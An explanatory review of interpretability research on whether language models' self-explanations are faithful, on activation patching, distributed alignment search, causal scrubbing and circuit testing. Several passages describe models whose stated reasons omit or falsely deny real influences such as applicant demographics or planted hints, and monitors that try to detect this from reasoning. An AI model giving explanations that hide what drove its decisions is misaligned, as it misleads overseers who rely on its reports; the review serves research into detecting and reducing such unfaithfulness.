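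To check the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply known biases, either secretly or openly. The search found 85% of the secret biases and correctly dropped all the open ones.

The 30% threshold is harder to defend than the statistical test. In the example with 100 and 60 flips, wording and luck could account for 60 flips in each direction, so the attribute may have caused only the other 40. If a model cited the attribute in exactly those 40 cases, its citation rate would be 25% of all 160 flips. That is below the threshold, so the search would still classify the bias as unverbalised. Comparing how often the model cites the attribute after real and placebo edits would help to show how often it omits the attribute because the attribute had no effect.

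The threshold can also hide a bias, because the search counts calling an attribute irrelevant as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographics in loan decisions and called them irrelevant. The search drops an attribute that a model cites this often, even if the attribute changed the decisions, in which case the model's denial would be false and would mislead an overseer more than silence would.

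### Supplying the missing fact

Researchers can test some explanations directly. If a model rejects an option because its description lacks a certain fact, adding the fact should make the model more likely to choose that option. Rastogi tested this on questions where models chose among four or six films or people, each with a short profile.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked which film's director died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. The answer did not change when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, or added either sentence to an option the model had not mentioned.

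The overall results are less clear. The table counts the cases where only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the option it had rejected.

| Models and options | Only the missing fact | Only the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 |
| The original three models, six options | 32 | 15 |

Only the difference in the top row remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest result did not depend on what the added sentence said. With six options, there were 36 cases where the model switched to the edited option only when an irrelevant sentence was in the rejected option's profile, and 9 where it switched only when the same sentence was in the unmentioned option's profile. The rejected option may have been the runner-up, so any change to it could tip the decision.

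The sentences that supplied the missing fact also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, which may explain some of their effect. Even a clear result would concern a new decision about an edited text. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact, but a model can act on a misreading, so these complaints could still be the reasons for its choices.

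### Inserting a flawed argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, edited the reasoning instead of the input. They inserted a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and compared the result with an ordinary run. A model passes if it meets two conditions. In both runs, its reasoning and answer must agree, unless the text explains a change of mind. The insertion must also change either the conclusion of the later reasoning or the answer.

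The benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas. Across 12 reasoning models, 49.7% of the outputs failed, mostly because the text became inconsistent after the insertion. A model might, for example, follow an argument for one answer and then give another without pointing out a mistake. The pass rate was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct a wrong step to finish a mathematical problem, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas a legal question may have several defensible lines of argument.

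Inconsistency was comparatively rare in the runs without an insertion, so this result doesn't mean that half of these models' ordinary explanations are false. A model that openly identifies the flaw and returns to its original answer would be responding well from an overseer's point of view, but it also fails under the scoring rule because the insertion changed neither conclusion.

Comparisons between versions of the same model are more informative. Han and colleagues tested two models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and again after further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The pass rate fell from 60% to 46% for one model and from 61% to 51% for the other. These rewards depend mainly on the final answer and the format, so they do little to keep the reasoning consistent with the answer.

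### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for self-explanations. Instead of looking for failures, they measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases come from the same dataset and differ in at most two features. The score is

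(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors, so its score is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations also did better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family.

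This advantage is evidence that models know something about their own decisions that outsiders don't. But explanations by other models achieved roughly 90% of the same improvement, so most of the benefit comes from reasons that a capable outsider could have guessed. One would expect this from Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Like a surrogate model, an explanation can also predict well while relying on a feature that the model being explained doesn't use, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

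Some explanations made prediction worse. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the genders.

Self-explanations can help people predict a model's decisions and still omit important influences. Suppose a lender's model decides 96% of applications by debt, and religion changes the outcome of the other 4%. Explanations that mention only debt would predict the model's decisions well on average but would be wrong about every application in that 4%. Planted-hint tests examine only cases where the hint changed the answer, while Mayne and colleagues average over all cases. They say an average may not give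 enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Their results support using self-explanations to learn a model's usual criteria, but an auditor looking for a particular bias can't rule it out just because the explanations don't mention it.

### Making explanations more faithful

Asking a model to think about its reasons doesn't reliably make its explanations more faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When the researchers asked the models to identify the key reasons first, the edits became more plausible, because they came closer to the evidence that people had marked as important, but less faithful, because they changed the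 classification less often.

Training has worked better, at least for planted hints. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that let another model predict what the answer would have been without the hint. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the model being trained rewrote it to state the hint's influence, and the researchers trained the model on the new version. The reward also discouraged the model from claiming that a hint had influenced it when the hint had made no difference. On one set of logic problems, the share of hint-driven answers that a monitor could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

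The improvement was much smaller for ordinary changes to a question, where prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. There was also little improvement for hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For these, a combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models for mentioning an inserted phrase if it had changed their answer, and for leaving it out otherwise. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as high as 0.66, and the improvement carried over to new datasets. However, they found a similar limit when the type of phrase changed. Training on randomly inserted words carried over only weakly to statements of the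 user's opinion in one model and not at all in the other, and training on users' opinions did not carry over to random words in either model.

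## How does activation patching test a cause inside the network?

Editing a prompt can show that a word changed a model's answer, but not where in the network the change took effect. To find out, researchers use activation patching. They copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how much the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. It works as follows for the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

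1. Run the model on the Paris prompt (the clean run) and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the Rome prompt (the altered run) and record the output.
3. Run the Rome prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the one saved from the Paris run. Later layers then compute from the new value.
4. Measure how much closer the output has moved to that of the clean run.
5. Repeat for every activation of interest.

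The usual measure of output is the logit difference. Here it is the score the model gives "France", before turning scores into probabilities, minus the score it gives "Italy". Take some invented numbers. The logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −6 in the altered run and 2 after the patch. The normalised effect is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.8,

so this one activation restored 80% of the difference between the two runs.

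Deleting the activation would be less informative than swapping it, because the activation may also carry the language of the sentence or the fact that it is about capitals, and deletion would remove all of this at once. The two prompts differ only in the city, so the swap changes only what depends on the city.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying from the clean run into the altered run tests sufficiency: whether the Paris activation is enough to bring back "France" when the prompt says Rome. Copying in the other direction tests necessity: whether the Paris prompt needs that activation to produce "France". Suppose putting the Rome activation into the Paris run lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 1, which is 30% of the way to the altered run. The activation is then nearly sufficient for "France", but the model can largely do without it, perhaps because another part of the network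 also represents the city.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C, which produces the output.

| | Restore A in the altered run | Disrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Output breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Output returns | No effect |

They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The altered prompt consists of random words. Disrupting either part breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Restoring the copying component alone doesn't bring the completion back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone does, because its saved activation already reflects both words.

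As with the earlier interventions on refusal, neither result shows that a component is the whole mechanism. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also patching unrelated activations as a control and checking that the effect carries over to new examples.

### Cheaper estimates

Every patch requires its own run, so researchers often use cheaper methods. One of them, direct attribution, splits the output into a share for each component. This is easy for a reward model because its layers all add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, and the reward is a weighted sum of the final total:

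reward = w · (input embedding) + Σ w · (output of component i) + constant,

where w holds the weights. In Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026), this took about 10 seconds for a pair of answers, while patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes.

The two methods ranked the components differently. Nadaf tested two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on one pair of answers for each of three qualities. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of each component's share and the size of its patching effect.

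| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward layers had the largest shares, but patching the first two layers had the largest effects. An early layer may add little to the reward directly, but its output feeds into every later layer. Nadaf also suggests that other paths compensate when a late layer changes.

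One pair per quality is too few to estimate how much the methods disagree in general. The patching results may also be partly artificial, because the largest patch changed the reward by 30.3, while Skywork's rewards for the two answers in a helpfulness pair differed by only 6.4 on average. A change that large may mean the patched layer no longer matched the rest of the network.

A different shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect of each patch from the gradient, as in the method that Guo and colleagues recommend for autoencoder features:

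estimated effect = (clean activation − altered activation) · gradient of the output.

With two ordinary runs and one backward pass, attribution patching estimates every activation's effect at once. It assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate throughout the swap. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to curvature, meaning that this rate changes. Suppose the output is σ(a), the squeezing function used in probes, and a patch moves a from 10 to −10. The output falls from almost 1 to almost 0, but the slope at 10 is so small that the estimated fall is about 0.001. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching misses real effects in this way when attention is saturated, and also when large positive and negative effects cancel.

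Attribution patching's error varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an R² of only 0.27 between estimated and real effects. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared estimated and real effects in two robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5. When they swapped direction words in the instructions, such as "left" and "right", attribution patching predicted a positive effect for π0.5, but activation patching found a negative one.

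Good results on one model are therefore not enough reason to trust the shortcut on another without checking it against some real patches. A few real patches may also be enough to correct it. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

### Backups and self-repair

Real patches can also miss causes. Suppose the output is max(a, b), the larger of two activations, and both are 5 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run.

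| Change to the clean run | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Disrupt a | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Disrupt b | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Disrupt both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disrupting activation a or b alone changes nothing, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that it makes researchers systematically miss causes. Restoring either activation in the altered run would show that it matters. But if the output also needs a third activation c, so that it equals min(max(a, b), c), restoring a alone does nothing either. Patching one activation at a time then misses a, whether the patch disrupts a or restores it. Testing every pair of components would help, but 64 components form 2,016 pairs, and some backups may involve more than two components.

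In the example, b was active all along. Parts of a language model can also become more active when another part fails. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers disabled one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), another had a larger effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%, so a component that normally adds 1 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation over a million tokens in Pythia-1B and found imperfect repair of many attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) in later layers. A small patching effect is therefore weak evidence that a component has a small role.

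Mueller also warns against assuming that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A boulder rolling towards a hiker makes him duck, and ducking saves him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect an intermediate step without affecting the final output. A previous study of Pythia 70M had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured how patches affected that feature instead of the model's answer, and found earlier features that detect numbers and increasing sequences.

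### Prompts, measures and averages

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A component that detects a question about capitals has much the same activation for Paris and Rome, so swapping it does almost nothing, even if the model could not answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several altered prompts. In one common task, the model must complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Replacing the names shows where the model represents them, while reversing the order of "John and Mary" shows where it represents their positions.

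The result also depends on how the output is measured. In the Paris example, a patch that damaged the model might leave "France" and "Italy" with equal scores. The logit difference would rise from −6 to 0, a normalised effect of 60%, even though the patch had restored no knowledge of France. Checking the two scores separately would reveal this. Changes in probability can also mislead, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

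Researchers usually average effects over many prompts, which can hide differences between groups of prompts. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a feature that seemed important for the task with John and Mary but was involved only when the repeated name came first. It also describes a steering experiment in which the average effect grew smoothly with steering strength, even though a significant fraction of examples moved in the wrong direction. Reporting the spread alongside the average would show that the effects differ, but not why.

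### Patching a single direction

A whole layer carries many things at once, so researchers often patch only one direction within its activation. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h_altered + (v · h_clean − v · h_altered) v.

Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the direction v. DAS adjusts v until patching along it changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

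Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) for Paris and (−1, 0) for Rome. Later layers don't use the first number, and they add twice the second to the logit difference. The second number is 0 for both cities, so the component contributes nothing to the logit difference, and patching its whole activation has no effect.

Patching from Paris into Rome along v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces Rome's value of v · h, −1/√2, with Paris's, 1/√2. This adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to Rome's activation, giving (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which never happens for either prompt, and the logit difference rises by 2. The first number correlates with the city and the second affects the output, but nothing in the model itself connects them.

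Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. One of its feed-forward layers computes 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on later layers. The researchers used DAS to look for a direction representing the order of the names in the John and Mary task. They measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would remove the preference, and a larger one would reverse it.

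| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that is read later | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, removing the unread part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, where "read later" means read by three attention heads known to copy the name, the effect persisted in both checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because all information from earlier layers must pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) followed this advice.

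### The dispute over the "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, point out in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the patch in the feed-forward layer changed only 4.2% of the model's answers. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it seldom changes the answer. Both groups found a much stronger direction in the residual stream, which changed at least 70% of answers.

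In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained to produce. This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentences for testing.

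Wu and colleagues base another objection on a toy network with three internal numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the input, but when they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, patching along the rest kept only 20% of the effect. They conclude that the test can reject a good direction.

The 20% comes from using a vector of length 0.45 in a formula that requires length 1. With the correct length, the patch keeps the whole effect, but the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also passes the test, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The toy network therefore shows that the test can pass bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

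The deeper disagreement is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues say that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers don't use, and that a learned direction that includes some of this variation reflects a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the feed-forward layer might contain two meaningful directions whose effects cancel. In the example with two numbers, patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers the logit difference by 2, exactly offsetting the effect of the other direction. Makelov and colleagues consider this explanation less likely, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

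Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that this cancellation is general. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output the opposite way. The usual training objective for DAS favours such directions because it rewards ever larger effects. On one task, patching the learned direction just before the output changed the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the entire input did, depending on the model. Across the wider set of tests, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not evidence of a better direction, and researchers should report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of patching the direction.

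It is less clear how often patches mislead in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions push activations outside their natural range, which may or may not matter. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but a patch could activate them. When they trained DAS on these models to switch "he" and "she", most of its successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. Measuring how far a patched activation lay from natural ones did not identify these cases.

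Liu and Chen then restricted later neurons in the original models to their natural ranges and checked whether successful patches still worked. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on activity outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one grammar test, but there they had deliberately kept DAS away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The check can miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its natural range and only the combination is unnatural, so the low figures don't rule the problem out.

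Researchers still disagree about whether a direction belongs to the model's mechanism if its effect normally cancels out. The answer depends partly on whether they treat whole layers or directions within them as the basic units. But the whole-layer result of −8% is the relevant measure of whether GPT-2's feed-forward layer helps choose the name on ordinary prompts. The 46.7% measures what the layer can do when a researcher puts it in a state that ordinary prompts don't produce.

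## How can an account of a whole mechanism be tested?

Activation patching can show that each of several parts affects the output. An account of a mechanism also covers what each part computes and how the parts combine, so two accounts can include the same parts and still differ on these points.

A network small enough to check by hand shows the problem. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This function is called XOR, for "exclusive or". Unit A is 1 if at least one input is 1, unit B is 1 if both are, and the output is 1 when A is 1 and B is 0.

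| Input (x1, x2) | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Patching shows that both units matter. In a run on (1, 0), replacing A with its value from (0, 0) changes the output to 0, and so does replacing B with its value from (1, 1). A researcher who knew only this might propose that A detects "only x1 is on", B detects "only x2 is on", and the output is 1 if either is active. This account includes the right units and predicts the right output for all four inputs, but it is wrong about what each unit does.

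Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar problem in the language model Qwen3-0.6B. He selected 12 neurons that affected its answers to two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. However, replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the answers, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they hold information about a particular country or its capital.

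### Causal scrubbing

If an account of a mechanism is right, many activations should be interchangeable. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) turns this idea into an algorithm called causal scrubbing. It makes every swap that the account implies is harmless in a single run, and measures how much worse the model performs.

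1. Write the hypothesis as a graph. Each node is a quantity, such as "are both inputs on?", and arrows show which quantities feed into which.
2. Match each node to a part of the network. According to the hypothesis, parts without a match don't matter.
3. Pick a reference input and note its correct answer.
4. Work backwards from the output. For each matched part, pick a random input that gives its node the same value as the reference input does, and use the activation from that input. Compute this activation from earlier parts that have had the same treatment.
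5. For the unmatched parts, use activations from random inputs.
6. Record the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), then repeat with many reference inputs and take the average.

The result is usually a percentage,

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_model is the normal model's loss and L_shuffled is its loss after someone shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and one unrelated to how the model works should score about 0%.

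For the XOR network, the loss is the share of wrong outputs. It is normally 0, and shuffling the answers raises it to 0.5. For the reference input (1, 0), the right account allows A's value to come from any input with at least one 1, and B's value from any input without two 1s. A is therefore still 1 and B is still 0, so the output stays correct. The same holds for the other reference inputs, so the loss stays at 0 and the account recovers 100%.

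The wrong account allows different swaps.

| Reference input | A may come from | Chance that A = 1 | B may come from | Chance that B = 1 | Chance of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2/3 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 2/3 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1/3 | 4/9 |

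The average loss is 7/18, or about 0.39, so this account recovers only 22%. Scrubbing distinguishes two accounts that make the same predictions about normal runs and name the same units.

Chan and colleagues replace activations with other real activations rather than zeros, which avoids mistaking a steady signal, such as the one from Yavuz's neurons, for information about the input.

### Brackets and repeated text

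Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports tests on two small transformers (the type of network behind most language models). One classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced and was almost always right. The team believed from earlier work that this model checked whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and whether the nesting depth, reading from right to left, ever fell below zero. In their account, two attention heads passed on the result of the count and a third passed on the result of the depth check.

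This first version recovered 88% of the loss. The team then added the claim that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket, which raised the score to 93%. The score fell when they added further claims about where the heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
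| The same, plus how the depth head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. The test of the last hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably but not completely accurate.

The percentages make the account look better than it is. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model that "recovered 72%" had a higher loss, 1.22. Its percentage is high only because it is measured against a loss of 4.30, the loss a very confident model gets when its answers are matched with the wrong strings. Still, the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering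 "unbalanced", so the account captures part of the mechanism.

The other model had two layers and predicted ordinary text. Such models often continue a repeated phrase. For example, they complete "Durs" with "ley" if "Dursley" appeared earlier. According to the usual account, one attention head records which token came before each token. A later head, called an induction head, finds a place where the current token appeared before and copies what followed it. On text where this should often help, a simple version of the account recovered only 35% of the loss. When the team allowed information to flow through additional paths, the account recovered 86%. Induction heads do matter to such models, but the simple account left out most of how they work.

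Buck Shlegeris, one of the team, later wrote that the team gave up interpretability research because of these negative results. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and he prefers to judge research on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that a published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well under scrubbing.

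### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A vague hypothesis can score 100%. For example, the hypothesis "the XOR network computes XOR" has a single node, matched to the output, so scrubbing swaps only outputs that are already the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about causal models in general, since one can describe any network as a single variable that equals its output. A score is therefore informative only if the reader also knows how detailed the hypothesis is, and two scores are hard to compare if one hypothesis is much more specific than the other.

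A hypothesis can also name a feature that closely resembles the right one. The first account of the bracket model left out the check on the opening bracket and still recovered 88%. The team could not have told from that figure that this part of the account was wrong, or what was missing.

Errors in a hypothesis can also cancel out. Suppose one part of a model makes it repeat phrases, and another part suppresses repetition where it would cause mistakes. On a dataset where repetition always helps, the second part only does harm. If a hypothesis omits this part, the test replaces its activations with random ones, which may improve the model's predictions and hide the damage from another omission. Because the measure averages loss over inputs, a scrubbed model's better predictions on some inputs can also hide worse predictions on others.

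Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that would change the score most. In the repetition example, the adversary could add the part that holds repetition back, and the score would then reveal the other omission. Passing the test would be more convincing with an adversary, but only to the extent that the adversary can find what is missing.

### Causal abstraction

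Scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Researchers can also make swaps that should change the answer, and check whether the new answer matches the account's prediction. This test is based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present as a foundation for research on the mechanisms inside networks. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

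An *alignment* between the algorithm and the network assigns each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, with a rule for translating that part's activations into the variable's values (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023). The test of an alignment is called an interchange intervention.

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
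2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give one variable the value it has for the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, but patch the matching part with its activation from the source input.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network give the same output after the intervention. The wrong account of the XOR network fails, for example, when the base is (1, 0), the source is (1, 1), and the swapped variable is the one matched to A. "Only x1 is on" is false for (1, 1), so the algorithm outputs 0. But A is 1 for both inputs, so the patch changes nothing and the network outputs 1. For each unit, the wrong account agrees with the network in 10 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an IIA of 62.5%. The right account agrees in all 16.

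Interchange interventions test what a variable does more strictly than scrubbing, because the algorithm has to predict the changed answer. They usually test the rest of the network less strictly, because it keeps running on the base input. Scrubbing gives the unmatched parts random activations, so it also tests the claim that they don't matter. It requires only a claim about which inputs are equivalent, not a rule for translating activations into values.

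Both tests need someone to propose the account first. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, from the Stanford AI Lab, notes that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss a structure that exists. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the disputed directions in GPT-2, reduces this problem by learning where in the activations a variable is encoded. DAS still needs a candidate algorithm, and researchers usually measure its success with IIA.

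### Testing published circuits

Many accounts describe a *circuit*, a small set of a network's components and connections that supposedly performs a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) introduces three statistical tests of whether a circuit performs the whole task and nothing else.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
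- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the remaining network's performance should have no relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They applied the tests to two transformers compiled from programs, whose circuits were therefore known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

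| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating a phrase (toy model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation (toy model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The John and Mary task (GPT-2 Small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 Small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from a real language model failed every test. About half of the connections in the circuit for years, and about 20% of those in the John and Mary circuit, could be removed without making the circuit a worse imitation of the model.

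These standards are demanding, and the circuits did much better on an easier one. Both GPT-2 circuits imitated the model significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The researchers had found something real, even if it was neither complete nor minimal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a similar pattern across the field, where circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

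Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no clear evidence of failure. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

### Many circuits that pass

Even a perfect score does not rule out other accounts that would score as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each one with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

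They then looked for ways to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 valid descriptions in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also did the reverse, taking two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each could be implemented. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 alignments that reached an IIA of 100%.

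Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit description. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, probably because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

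Some of these explanations conflict less than one would expect from the totals. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. With a cut-off between 0 and 1 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off between 1 and 2 it is an AND gate. Both labels roughly describe a neuron that counts how many inputs are on. Giving every neuron a yes-or-no label increases the number of descriptions, but this doesn't explain why 85 different circuits work.

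Researchers can search a language model for alternative circuits, even though they can't list every circuit in it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that solve the John and Mary task when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name 100% of the time. They also found a circuit of just three connections. For each of those connections, the search could find another good circuit that didn't use it.

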